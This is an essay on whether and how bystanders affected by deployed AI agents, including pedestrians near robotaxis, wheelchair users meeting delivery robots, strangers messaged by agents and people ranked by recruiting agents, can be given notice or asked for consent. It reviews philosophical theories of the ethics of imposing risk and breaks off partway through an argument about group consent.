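# Notice and Consent for Bystanders Exposed to Risks from Deployed AI Agents

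## Who counts as a bystander, and what it means to be exposed to a decision policy

AI agents are AI systems that act in the physical or digital world with little step-by-step human direction. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a program that reads its owner's email, books travel and writes to people on the owner's behalf. Most discussion of companies' duties here concerns the customer, who has accepted terms of service and can stop using the product. But agents also affect people who never chose them, such as pedestrians, strangers who receive messages, or job candidates whose names turn up in a search. Factories, cars and medical experiments have long imposed risks on people who did not ask for them, and two traditional answers are to tell those people about the risk (notice) and to ask their permission (consent). How well either answer carries over to AI agents depends a good deal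 on who the people are and what they face.

### Users, deployers and everyone else

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay on how independently agents operate, defines the user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. This narrow definition is useful for separating users from bystanders. A robotaxi's user is the rider who orders it, not a woman crossing the road in front of it, even if much of the car's computing concerns her.

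The provider builds the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer decides to use it for a purpose. One company may do both, or a supermarket may deploy delivery robots that another firm makes. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines both terms, but its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in a "personal non-professional activity". Someone who uses an agent to manage their own inbox is therefore not a deployer under the Act, although strangers who receive the agent's emails are in much the same position as if a company had sent them. For questions about bystanders, it makes more sense to count private individuals as deployers too.

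A bystander is a person affected by an AI agent who does not use it, did not deploy it and has not agreed to deal with it. Several other terms describe roughly the same person. Roboticists write of "incidentally copresent persons", and *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) points out that some cleaning and delivery robots may mainly meet such people. Privacy lawyers prefer "third party". The EU definitions mention "affected persons" once, in the definition of AI literacy, but do not say who they are.

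Four cases cover most of the ground:

- A pedestrian stands at a street corner while a robotaxi with nobody inside crosses in front of her. Its software has classified her as a person and tracked her movements, and how the car drives depends on what it predicts she will do.
- A wheelchair user meets a delivery robot on a narrow pavement, where one of them has to give way. She cannot step down into the road, so a robot that stops at the only ramp costs her far more than it costs anyone on foot.
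- A stranger receives messages from a software agent that somebody he has never met sent on an errand. He cannot tell whether a person wrote them, and answering takes his time and may give away information about him.
- A recruiter's agent searches public profiles and either ranks a woman too low for anyone to call her or blocks her from the list altogether. She never applied, and nothing happens to her that she could notice.

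### Meeting an agent, and feeling its effects without meeting it

The first three people encounter the agent on the street or in the inbox, but the woman whom the recruiter's agent ranks never does. She still fits the category of affected individuals in NIST's *Appendix A*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk. That category covers people "directly or indirectly affected", including those who don't interact with the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives another example, an agent that calls an outside service and so changes the account of someone who took no part in the exchange.

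The distinction matters because people who encounter an agent can be notified at that moment, for example by a sign on a car or a label on a message. The ranked woman never encounters the agent, so somebody would have to work out that it affected her, find her and tell her.

But people can encounter an agent without being aware of it. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports street trials in which most passers-by walked past the robot without noticing it. Many were commuters intent on getting somewhere. An animated flag pole made little difference, but a sound drew more glances. The stranger with the messages has also encountered an agent, but may believe it was a person.

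The effects of an encounter continue after the car drives off. *The Third-Party Privacy Problem* (Sella-Villa, 2026) starts with the same street corner and describes how the robotaxi stores some of what it recorded about the pedestrian, which the company later uses to train future fleets. The same person therefore helps shape how cars treat people in places she may never visit, and is herself exposed to driving behavior that other pedestrians helped shape.

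### Why a policy differs from a driver's reaction

A decision policy is the written or learned rule that determines what an agent does in response to what it observes. A robotaxi that brakes late for a pedestrian may be doing exactly what its policy prescribes, whereas we usually judge a human driver's late braking as the reaction of one tired or distracted person with half a second to respond. Somebody settled the robotaxi's policy in advance, with time to consider it, and the provider then copied it across a fleet, so it applies to everyone the fleet meets.

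The word "settled" needs some care when the policy is learned, because nobody at the company may have written a rule about wheelchairs. People there still picked the training data, chose the tests and decided that the results were good enough for release, and a bystander could reasonably ask for the reasons behind each of those decisions.

Policies also shape human driving. Legislators set speed limits and licensing ages knowing that some choices will lead to more deaths than others. These policies differ from a fleet's software partly in degree. Drivers under the same speed limit still respond in slightly different ways, while the software determines the response itself, down to how much room the car leaves when it passes someone.

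Suppose a city has a million residents, each of whom encounters robotaxis 10,000 times a year (about 27 times a day), and each encounter carries a one-in-a-billion chance of serious injury.

Yearly risk to each resident: 10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Expected injuries in the city each year: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

Each resident has little reason to worry about their own risk of serious injury, which is only about 1 in 2,000 even over fifty years. The deployer, however, faces an expected ten serious injuries a year across the city. If the injuries are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000, so whoever approves this policy can be almost certain that it will seriously injure people, without knowing which people. If a software update doubles the risk per encounter to two in a billion, no resident could detect the change from experience, but the city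 should expect ten more injuries a year.

Assuming that injuries occur independently is optimistic, because cars that share software share its faults, whereas a city's human drivers do not all start making the same new mistake at once. An average of ten injuries a year could therefore mean nine years without an injury and then a hundred in the tenth.

The average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 10,000 of the residents use wheelchairs and the policy handles them badly, with a twenty in a billion chance of injury per encounter. Each of them then faces a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and together they should expect two injuries a year. If the city's total is still ten, the average is unchanged, but one per cent of the population suffers a fifth of the injuries.

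None of this means the city should ban the cars. Human drivers injure people too, and the net risk (the fleet's expected harm minus that of the driving it replaces) may well be negative, judging by Waymo's figures for its own robotaxis. But risk can rise for some group even if the total falls, and a lower total doesn't settle whether the people at risk should have had a say.

### Telling people and asking them

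Notice is information that an agent is present or acting. It may also include who is responsible and what the risk is, and it requires no reply. Consent is a person's own informed and voluntary permission for an act that would wrong them without it. The person must be able to refuse, and the act must stop if they do. For example, a sticker on a delivery robot gives notice, but a person who reads it and keeps walking along the pavement has not consented by doing so.

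The EU AI Act defines informed consent, but only for "subjects" who take part in tests of an AI system under real-world conditions. It has no equivalent definition for people who merely live where a finished product operates.

Even if notice is not a weak form of consent, it can help a person avoid a risk, adapt to it, identify who is responsible, or contest the policy politically. Information that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

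Notice can help someone avoid a risk only if it arrives before the exposure and the person has somewhere else to go. A map of the streets that delivery robots use might let the wheelchair user choose another route, if another route has ramps. The pedestrian's prospects are worse. Sella-Villa describes vehicle sensors as increasingly leaving people to choose between protecting their privacy and opting out of public space, but people who have to get to work can hardly opt out.

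Most people near robots adapt to them. To do so, they need to predict the machine's next move, and a company's name on its side doesn't help. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport and found that the machines could disrupt the flow of people because they lacked the mutual adjustment pedestrians use to pass one another. A robot halts abruptly, the people around it halt too, and nobody knows who should go first. The same work reviews studies of delivery robots whose makers present them as fully autonomous, although people on the pavement keep clearing a path for them. In Tallinn, passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports the worry that this amounts to free labour for delivery companies. Giving notice to help people adapt can therefore shift the work of avoiding trouble from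 the deployer to the bystander, and that work falls hardest on people who cannot easily step aside.

Identification matters mostly after something has gone wrong and a bystander wants an answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that an affected outsider may need only four facts: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a route to correction. This is far less than a full technical log, and it would be enough for the stranger with the messages. But it can be unclear which organisation is responsible. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) observes that a vendor may run an agent that acts under a customer's authority. The vendor can then shut the agent down, while the customer can withdraw its authority to act. A useful notice would specify which party can do each.

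People who want to contest a policy politically need yet another kind of information, facts about the policy as a whole. A resident who wants the city council to lower the fleet's speed near schools needs to know that ten injuries are expected, a fifth of them to wheelchair users. She can't learn that from a sign on a particular car, and the deployer is much better placed to know it than she is. These facts are just as useful to people who have never encountered a robotaxi, and they can reach the public through a newspaper or a hearing. Supporting a political challenge is also the only purpose that notice can serve for the ranked woman without anybody having to find her. If recruiters must publish how their agents rank people, she and others like her can object to the rule without first proving what it did to them.

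### Why the user's consent does not cover anyone else

Deployers collect consent from users, but that consent does not cover bystanders, because consent releases other people only from duties they owe to the person who gives it. A robotaxi passenger can accept the risk of the ride for herself but not for a pedestrian. This limit is especially easy to overlook with software agents, where the user has clicked through screens granting access to mail, calendars and shared files.

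Sella-Villa's account of personal data helps show where consent fails to cover bystanders. A first party, such as the driver of a car, deals directly with whoever controls the data. A passenger is a second party, who can at least ask the driver to turn something off. A third party, such as a pedestrian, may have no relationship with either of them, and so no way to object. When a robotaxi is empty, there may not even be a user present whose consent anyone could stretch to cover the pedestrian.

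The gap is easier to miss with software agents, because the user often has every right to open the files. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their accounts. An employee might link OpenClaw to the team's shared workspace and ask for a summary of discussions and a list of follow-ups. The employee has permission to do this, but the agent can now use the comments and working habits of colleagues who may not know it exists. Jin and colleagues call this asymmetric consent, meaning that one person enables the system and many others feel the effects.

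Asking bystanders for permission can also fail. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how its first author added a personal agent called Liv to a group chat, asking some members but not others. Even those who agreed tended to picture an ordinary chatbot whose memory, if it had one, belonged to whoever was talking to it. The paper calls this "permission of presence without permission of processing". This is one author's experience with one agent, so it is weak evidence of how common the misunderstanding is, but it shows that people can sincerely agree to less than the person asking thinks they have.

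People routinely write to strangers, summarise meetings and recommend one candidate over another without asking everybody concerned. Nobody thinks they should ask, and that seems right. So although a user's permission doesn't change a bystander's claims, this doesn't show how strong those claims are, or that the deployer must ask every bystander. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), which reports on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, lists as unresolved whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people who never interacted with it.

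Developers often recognise that these people exist. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and found that 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was about designing contestable AI in general. A single researcher did most of the coding, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish. But a procedure that outsiders cannot find is of little use to the stranger with the messages, or to the software maintainer whom an agent publicly attacked.

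Research on remedies is similarly thin. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but involve other people. Someone had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks it catalogued. The working examples of consent and control for affected people mostly limit what the assistant captures, by cropping camera images or filtering out nearby voices. Real-time consent and bystander opt-outs were still proposals.

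## Whether exposing someone to risk wrongs them

A bystander can complain that nobody told her about a risk, or asked her, only if exposing her to it needed some justification. The exposure plainly needed justification when a robotaxi hits someone. The question is harder when nobody is harmed. Suppose a woman is walking home with headphones on when a robotaxi misjudges the gap beside a parked van and passes a few centimetres behind her. She doesn't notice, and she gets home safely.

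In the example city, ten billion encounters a year lead to about ten serious injuries, so the risks the fleet imposes almost never result in serious injury. Philosophers call a risk "pure" when the harm it threatens never happens, and some, including Rowe in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, add that the person exposed never knows of the risk. The woman would have no claim in negligence because the law requires harm, a rule that Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, want to abolish. Many people will still feel that somebody wronged her, but it is hard to say what the wrong was.

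### Whether the near miss harmed her

On the most direct account, the near miss harmed her. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, distinguishes "outcome-harm", such as a broken leg, from "risk-harm", which a person suffers from exposure alone. On this view, people would rather not face a chance of injury and have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so exposing them to such risks leaves them worse off. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adapts one of Finkelstein's examples, in which an airline lets a full plane take off with a defect that could stop an engine. It seems natural to say that these passengers are worse off than passengers on a sound plane, even if everybody lands safely. The woman on the pavement would likewise have preferred the car to keep its distance.

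Rowe objects that if risk is itself a harm, nobody can say when the harm happens. He imagines a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and shoots a man on a park bench if it draws number 13. There is no risk before anyone starts the machine and none after it has drawn a ball, so the harm would have to occur while the balls tumble. But suppose someone who knew every cause at work could predict for certain that the machine would not draw number 13. A guardian of the man's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, yet removing it would be worth something if the risk were itself a harm.

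This is less far-fetched for robotaxis than for lottery balls. An engineer with the logs might replay the encounter in simulation, with the same software and sensor readings, and watch the car miss the woman every time. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies to Rowe that whether someone was at risk depends on what an ideal reasoner who knew all the relevant facts would have believed. Risk in this sense is a fact about the world, like temperature, and it can set back a person's interest in safety just as dangerous heat can. If perfect prediction was possible, the man on the bench faced no risk, and Rowe's example proves nothing. This answers Rowe, but it also implies that the more predictable the car turns out to have been, the less the woman has to complain about, even if the people who released the software had no idea whether it would miss her.

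The size of the risk also depends on how someone describes the situation, whereas a broken leg does not. Among all pedestrians that evening, the chance of injury might have been one in a billion. Among pedestrians next to parked vans, it might have been one in a million, and among people walking exactly where she walked, zero.

Some risks plausibly are harms. Steigleder mentions toxins that leave hidden changes in the body, so that fewer further causes are needed to bring on an illness. A worker who has inhaled such a toxin is in a worse state from that day on, whereas the robotaxi left the woman unchanged. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases, so its moral importance must come from something other than harm. The older view still has defenders, including Zhou, who holds in *Undesirably risky affairs* that people exposed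 to unwanted risks can suffer harm. But Bowen's conclusion looks right for the near miss.

### Whether she lost a safe option

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues instead that the loss is one of freedom. An autonomous life requires a sufficient range of acceptable options, and a risk removes some of them, much as a hidden trap removes the option of walking safely down a path, even if the walker doesn't know about it. In another of Oberdiek's examples, which Steigleder retells, every red car of a certain model explodes in use, so a buyer who has never heard of the fault still can't choose a safe red one. On this account, the robotaxi took away the woman's option of walking safely along that bit of pavement, at least for a second or two.

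A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that the word "limits" is only a metaphor here, since the woman did walk there and nothing happened to her. Steigleder adds that losing a route often matters little. Workmen who dig up a pavement close off more of it than a robotaxi does, and for longer, but people hardly mind if the holes are fenced and there is a safe way round. A trap is worse because someone might fall into it. The lost route matters because of the danger, so it can't explain why the danger matters.

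It is also unclear how the autonomy account would distinguish large risks from small ones, since a trap that springs one time in two and one that springs one time in two hundred both make a path unsafe. A research plan from Stockholm University, *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, raises this difficulty for both Finkelstein and Oberdiek, because neither explains how strong a person's right against a particular risk is.

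Oberdiek's idea fits the fleet better than it fits the near miss. If robotaxis regularly misjudge wheelchairs at one crossing, a wheelchair user loses a safe route for as long as the policy runs, which is a real loss even if no car hits her.

### Whether only collisions matter

Perhaps, then, the woman suffered nothing. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued that statements about risk mostly reflect what people don't know. Steigleder illustrates the argument with a toxin that makes a quarter of exposed workers seriously ill. In a deterministic world, workers with certain characteristics will fall ill and the rest won't. An observer who knew each worker's constitution would find nobody with a 25% risk, because that figure describes the group. By the same reasoning, the few centimetres behind the woman are only evidence about how often this policy hits people.

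Perry (2003) argues in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* that exposing someone to risk can matter morally even when no collision occurs. In his view, people have a core interest in not being harmed, and because that interest is so important, they also have a secondary interest in not being exposed to certain risks, which a right can protect. Steigleder doubts that Perry can hold both that the risk isn't real for each worker and that it threatens each worker's rights.

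The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a related puzzle about what people ought to do. Someone gives a patient a pill that he believes is medicine but is actually poison. If what he ought to do depends on the facts alone, then he ought not to have given the pill. By the same standard, there was nothing wrong with a manoeuvre that in fact hit nobody.

Steigleder gives the example of a man who picks up a pistol from a table without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so the companion was never in danger. The man still shouldn't have done it, even if the companion never finds out, because any reasonable person would have assumed that the pistol might be loaded. People have to act on what they can know at the time, and a robotaxi company releasing new software can't yet know what collisions will follow.

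Rowe, too, thinks an act can wrong someone without harming him. In his example, a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, and on one account she wrongs him because she doesn't treat him as a person to whom she owes a justification. But the robotaxi had no driver. If anyone wronged the woman, it was the people who approved the policy, perhaps a year earlier, for everyone the fleet would meet. If they tested it properly around parked vans and had good reason to think it safe, it is hard to see how they wronged her. If they knew the cars cut too close and released the software anyway without a good enough reason, they wronged her and everyone else who walks past a parked van, including people the cars happened to give plenty of room.

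### The right against risk and the paralysis problem

If they did wrong her, she presumably had a right against what they did. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, sets out the case for such a right, which comes to four steps:

1. Everyone has a right that others not injure or kill them.
2. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man infringes one of the man's rights, even if the chamber is empty and he never wakes.
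3. It can't be the right in step 1, because nobody injured him.
4. So people also have a right that others not expose them to a risk of injury.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Smith supports it by arguing that no amount of enjoyment could justify the game, that anyone nearby may use force to stop it, and that the state may punish the player. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could reply that the player behaved terribly without infringing any right, but would then find it hard to explain why the sleeping man in particular has a complaint.

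The trouble comes from adding two more steps:

5. Almost everything people do exposes somebody else to some risk.
6. Nobody may infringe a right without the consent of the person who holds it.

Smith's example is making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Together, the six steps imply that nobody may make toast without asking the neighbours, and that a driver needs permission from everyone along the route. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and Robert Nozick raised it in 1974. The argument would keep both robotaxis and human drivers off the streets.

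Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the field in 2011, treat paralysis as half of a dilemma. The obvious alternative to individual rights is to allow any exposure with a net benefit, but then a city could concentrate injuries among wheelchair users as long as the population as a whole benefited. Some philosophers have turned to contractualism, which asks what each person could reasonably reject. Those who want to keep the right have to weaken step 4, so that it no longer covers every risk, or step 6, so that some infringements are permissible.

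### Drawing a line at small risks

The simplest repair is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* illustrates the intuition with driving, which is unacceptable if the chance of running over a pedestrian is one in ten but acceptable if it is one in a billion.

Smith describes two problems with this. First, if the threshold is one in 500,000, the roulette player could choose at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of killing the sleeping man would be one in 600,000, so the player would infringe no right, although the game still seems outrageous in a way that making toast doesn't. The second problem concerns the number of people exposed, and Smith illustrates it with an example from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical into a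 pond, exposing his one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river, exposing a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance each. Under the threshold, he may use the river but not the pond, even though dumping the chemical in the river is almost two-thirds likely to harm somebody.

A robotaxi fleet resembles the river, and it raises a further difficulty, because the verdict depends on what one counts. Here is the example fleet measured against a threshold of one in 500,000:

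| What is counted | Risk of serious injury | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2,000 times lower |
| One resident over a year | 1 in 100,000 | 5 times higher |
| One wheelchair user over a year, if the policy handles wheelchairs badly | 1 in 5,000 | 100 times higher |
| The whole policy over a year | Near certainty that somebody is injured | Far higher |

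A resident reaches the threshold after 2,000 encounters, which takes 73 days. The wheelchair user reaches it in less than four days. If the fleet starts on 1 January, it infringes almost nobody's rights until the middle of March, when it begins to infringe nearly everybody's. It is hard to believe that a right works like this.

Counting each encounter separately is the hardest choice to defend, because the company doesn't decide on encounters one at a time. It approves a policy that it expects to expose the same person thousands of times. Counting the whole policy's risk has a different problem. No particular person faces the near certainty that somebody will be hurt, so the right would have to belong to the city as a group, and Dennis McKerlie pointed out that group rights fit badly into a theory about individuals. The remaining option is to count each person's total exposure to the policy,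 but this is easy to get around. If ten companies each ran a tenth of the cars, each would expose a resident to a risk of one in a million a year, well below the threshold, but her overall chance of ending up in hospital would be the same.

Sune Holm, whose work on paralysis Smith discusses, argues that the threshold reply fails as it stands because nobody has adequately explained where the morally relevant threshold lies. Other rights don't seem to have a threshold, since stealing a hairpin infringes a property right just as stealing a car does.

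The company's figures may also be wrong. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that for people who aren't experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose the company has tested its cars in 100 million encounters without a serious injury. That result would have a 90% chance if the true risk were one in a billion per encounter, and still a 61% chance if it were five in a billion, so the test barely distinguishes between the two.

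Smith's own solution keeps the threshold but applies it to how abnormal an injury would be, rather than how improbable. An injury is more abnormal the more special explanation it would need. If somebody's toaster kills a neighbour, the death needs a special explanation, such as bad wiring or a gas leak. A death in a game of Russian roulette needs none, because one of the revolvers in the pile was loaded, however many were empty. On this view, playing Russian roulette always infringes a right, while making toast doesn't. The river case is also no longer a loophole. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to be poisoned, it must be normal for some particular person to be poisoned, and therefore for each of them when they are all in the same position.

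It isn't obvious whether robotaxis are more like the toaster or the lottery. A collision usually has a specific explanation, such as a dirty sensor or a child running out from behind a van, which makes the car like the toaster. Across the deployer's whole fleet, though, the risk looks more like a lottery, because somebody is going to be hit and no special explanation is needed for why it was this person. Smith insists that "normal" doesn't mean "frequent", so the ten expected injuries don't settle the matter. He also accepts that the answer can depend on how one describes the act. An injury is abnormal if the act is "driving past a wheelchair user", and much less so if it is "driving past a wheelchair user with software known to misjudge wheelchairs". This gives a sensible result at least for known faults, since a deployer who has learned of a flaw can no longer treat the injuries it causes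 as abnormal.

### Paying for the risk

McCarthy disputes step 6 but not step 4. He argues that every unconsented risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can outweigh a right. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's medicine without asking if nothing else will save his life. A right against risk is stronger when the possible harm is worse or more likely. On this view, the river case is worse than the pond case because it involves a million infringements. Making toast remains permissible because it infringes the neighbours' rights only very slightly.

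Smith finds it jarring that a person's right could count for less than somebody's wish for toast, a problem philosophers call the cheapening of rights. McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast, and answers that the player intends to impose a risk. In reply, Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the game on a sleeping person because a third party has promised him a slice of toast. The man wants only the toast, but that does not excuse him. A company that saves money on sensors while knowing the risk to pedestrians is in much the same position, since nobody there wants to endanger anyone either.

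McCarthy also holds that people can owe compensation for a risk even if no harm follows. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (Handfield and Pisciotta 2005) describes a hospital visitor whom researchers accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill, any compensation will come when she is dying and the money can do little for her. Paying her for the risk straight away avoids this problem.

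For the fleet, suppose that a serious injury calls for $1 million in compensation.

One encounter: $1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = a tenth of a cent.

One resident over a year: 10,000 × $0.001 = $10.

The whole city over a year: 1,000,000 × $10 = $10 million.

The company would expect to pay the same $10 million if it paid only for injuries, giving $1 million to each of the ten people it injured. A man with a shattered hip would then get $1 million instead of the $10 he gets when the company pays for risk, though a woman whom the car narrowly missed would get nothing. It's hard to see why anyone would prefer paying for risk when the injured person is alive and can use the money.

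Holm argues that McCarthy's proposal brings paralysis back. A cook who owes every neighbour a fraction of a cent for each slice of toast is allowed to cook, but will never finish paying. A robotaxi company could make such payments much more easily, because it keeps records and could send every resident a cheque, but it couldn't compensate people who died. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes a limit for harms that money can't make good. On this view, it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than people could realistically repair. One way to apply this limit to a fleet would be to ask what happens if a shared fault injures a hundred people in a day and the hospitals can't treat them all.

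Endörfer gives compensation a more limited role, as part of a compromise over highly beneficial activities whose prohibition would cause large losses. This seems about right. Compensation makes it easier to defend allowing the cars to operate, but a resident who would prefer that they keep well away from her is given $10 instead.

### The rights of people who act

Steigleder thinks the paralysis problem comes from considering only the people exposed to risk. They have a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. But the people who act also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk, because banning all such actions would leave everyone with very little freedom. The exposed come first in this scheme because the other person decides whether to act.

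He therefore distinguishes two kinds of risk. "F-risks" (for freedom) are permitted from the start, because a general ban would restrict people too much. "W-risks" (for well-being) require a special reason, because a general permission would leave people too exposed. Such a reason could be the informed and voluntary agreement of those affected, or a conflicting right that is more important. Having a heavy cold around other people is normally an F-risk, as long as the sufferer takes some care. Driving is also an F-risk, although Steigleder admits that this example is controversial, because an attentive driver on well-regulated streets can be sufficiently sure of not hitting a pedestrian who follows the rules. If the driver stops paying attention, driving becomes a W-risk.

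This handles the near miss well, because the answer depends on whether the people responsible for the policy took the precautions they should have, regardless of whether the woman noticed anything. The fleet is harder, because one careful driver can expect never to hit anybody, but a company with ten billion encounters a year expects ten serious injuries however careful it is. Steigleder also counts a risk as a W-risk if it appears controllable but would affect very many people if control failed, and a software fault shared by every car in a city might well qualify. Operating one robotaxi could then be permissible, while operating a thousand identical ones would need a special reason.

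It also matters whose freedom a ban would restrict. A company barred from selling driverless taxi rides surely has a weaker claim to freedom of action than a person barred from driving to work. The better argument for allowing driverless taxis rests on the freedom of the riders, especially blind people who have never been able to drive.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which gives way only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Neighbours can accept the small risks of each other's cooking because each of them gets to cook. The condition must hold for each person separately, so a large benefit to a city doesn't justify exposing someone who only loses from the arrangement.

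Steigleder is sceptical of appeals to reciprocity. Drivers may impose equal risks on one another, but that reasoning doesn't cover pedestrians or cyclists who never drive. Nobody can easily tell whether the risks people impose on each other balance out across all areas of life. Robotaxis make simple reciprocity even less plausible, because a pedestrian cannot endanger a robotaxi company in any way comparable to how its cars endanger her. Her benefit has to come from something else, most obviously safer streets.

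Suppose that human drivers used to expose every resident to a one-in-50,000 chance of serious injury each year, or twenty injuries across the city. The fleet replaces them and cuts the total to ten. The woman with the headphones now faces half her old risk, so Hansson's condition is plausibly met for her, even counting the near miss. But suppose the software handles wheelchairs badly, and a wheelchair user's risk rises tenfold, to one in 5,000. The ten injuries that the city avoids do not benefit her. The company could fix the software or keep the cars off her usual routes. It could also offer her something in return, such as free accessible rides, but it would need to know what those are worth to her and to each of the other 9,999 wheelchair users in the city.

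## Why individual consent is hard to obtain from bystanders

The simplest way to learn how much the risk matters to the city's 10,000 wheelchair users is to ask them. If they all accepted it, perhaps in exchange for the free rides, it would be hard to say that the company was wronging them. Surgeons need their patients' consent before operating, and some writers on engineering ethics think companies should need consent before exposing people to a new technology.

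### What valid consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid only if she has the capacity to decide, receives information from the doctor, understands it, chooses voluntarily, is able to refuse, and expresses permission somehow, even if only by holding out an arm for the needle. A. John Simmons's *Consent* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the person must intend to consent and that what they consent to must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, won't enforce an agreement to become a slave.

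In medicine, a patient with no training can overrule specialists, and a competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion that would save her life. Philosophers disagree about why. Doctors must respect a refusal even when everyone around the patient thinks it is a mistake, and one possible reason for the veto, that patients are the best judges of their own good, doesn't explain this. The veto may instead protect autonomy, but a surgeon who tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient gravely wrongs her without thwarting anything she was doing at the time. Other accounts start from the body, and Gerald Dworkin remarked that he could move out of a house he disliked but not out of his body.

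Other people can accept a patient's veto over her own treatment because little else depends on it. If she refuses, the surgeon goes on to the next patient. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of the consent rule excludes trivial interventions and cases that put third parties in severe jeopardy.

### Where consent fails for the four bystanders

Any fleet's cars will meet people who may not be competent to consent, such as small children and people with dementia, often with nobody beside them who could decide on their behalf. But suppose all four of the bystanders described earlier are competent adults, and the deployers sincerely want their permission.

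The company could write to the pedestrian and explain that its cars give her a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury each year. She might misunderstand the figure, although some philosophers think consent is valid as long as the person had a fair opportunity to understand. She could also return a signed form. The first condition of consent to fail is her ability to refuse. If she ticks "no", the cars will still drive down her street, because her neighbours ticked "yes" and the company has no easy way to avoid her alone.

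A wheelchair user probably knows more about delivery robots than the people who approved them, but her consent to one may not be voluntary. If a robot stops at the only ramp and asks through a loudspeaker whether it may go first, she may say yes only because she would otherwise be stuck in the road. Lacking a decent alternative doesn't always invalidate consent, since a dying patient can validly agree to an unpleasant drug that is her only hope. But Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that consent is insufficiently voluntary when the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options, as a robber's offer does. The robot's question seems to fit that description, because the ramp was free until the robot arrived.

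The stranger who receives the messages doesn't know that he is dealing with an agent. If he learned this from the first message, he would be the easiest of the four to ask for consent, because he could refuse by not replying.

Consent fails earliest for the woman whom the recruiter's agent ranks. The agent has to search for people like her and read their profiles before anyone can ask her, and both are part of what she would be asked to permit. The recruiter could still ask her before the agent ranks her, but most recruiters would presumably find it easier to leave out anyone they had to ask.

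Even clear consent covers less than it appears to. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people consent to an action under some description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences or more specific features. A patient can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. This helps explain why someone can permit an agent's presence without permitting its processing. In one of the group chats described in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, a woman was hurt that the agent Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby, but nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to another member. Similarly, a resident who accepts "driverless taxis" hasn't accepted software that misjudges wheelchairs, and an update that doubles the risk would require the company to ask everybody again.

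### Hansson's argument and the veto

Hansson, who proposed the fair exchange of risks, doesn't think better forms would solve this. He argues that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions about groups:

1. In clinical medicine, informed consent concerns one identifiable person at a time.
2. Engineering and planning decisions affect many people together.
3. Nobody can say precisely who those people are.
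4. Informed consent gives each person a veto, and it isn't realistic to give one to everybody whom a project affects.
5. A request for consent presents the public with a finished proposal, when people should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.
6. So informed consent doesn't suit a company's dealings with groups, though it may suit its dealings with individual customers and employees.

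Step 3 seems the least troubling, because people can be asked for consent without being identified in advance. A hospital can't name next year's patients, but it can ask each of them on arrival. Pedestrians are harder to ask because a street has no check-in point, and a self-driving car that stopped to ask them would create a hazard.

Step 4 is more serious. Suppose the company writes only to the 10,000 wheelchair users, with an offer so good that each would independently accept it with probability 0.999.

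Chance that all of them accept: 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

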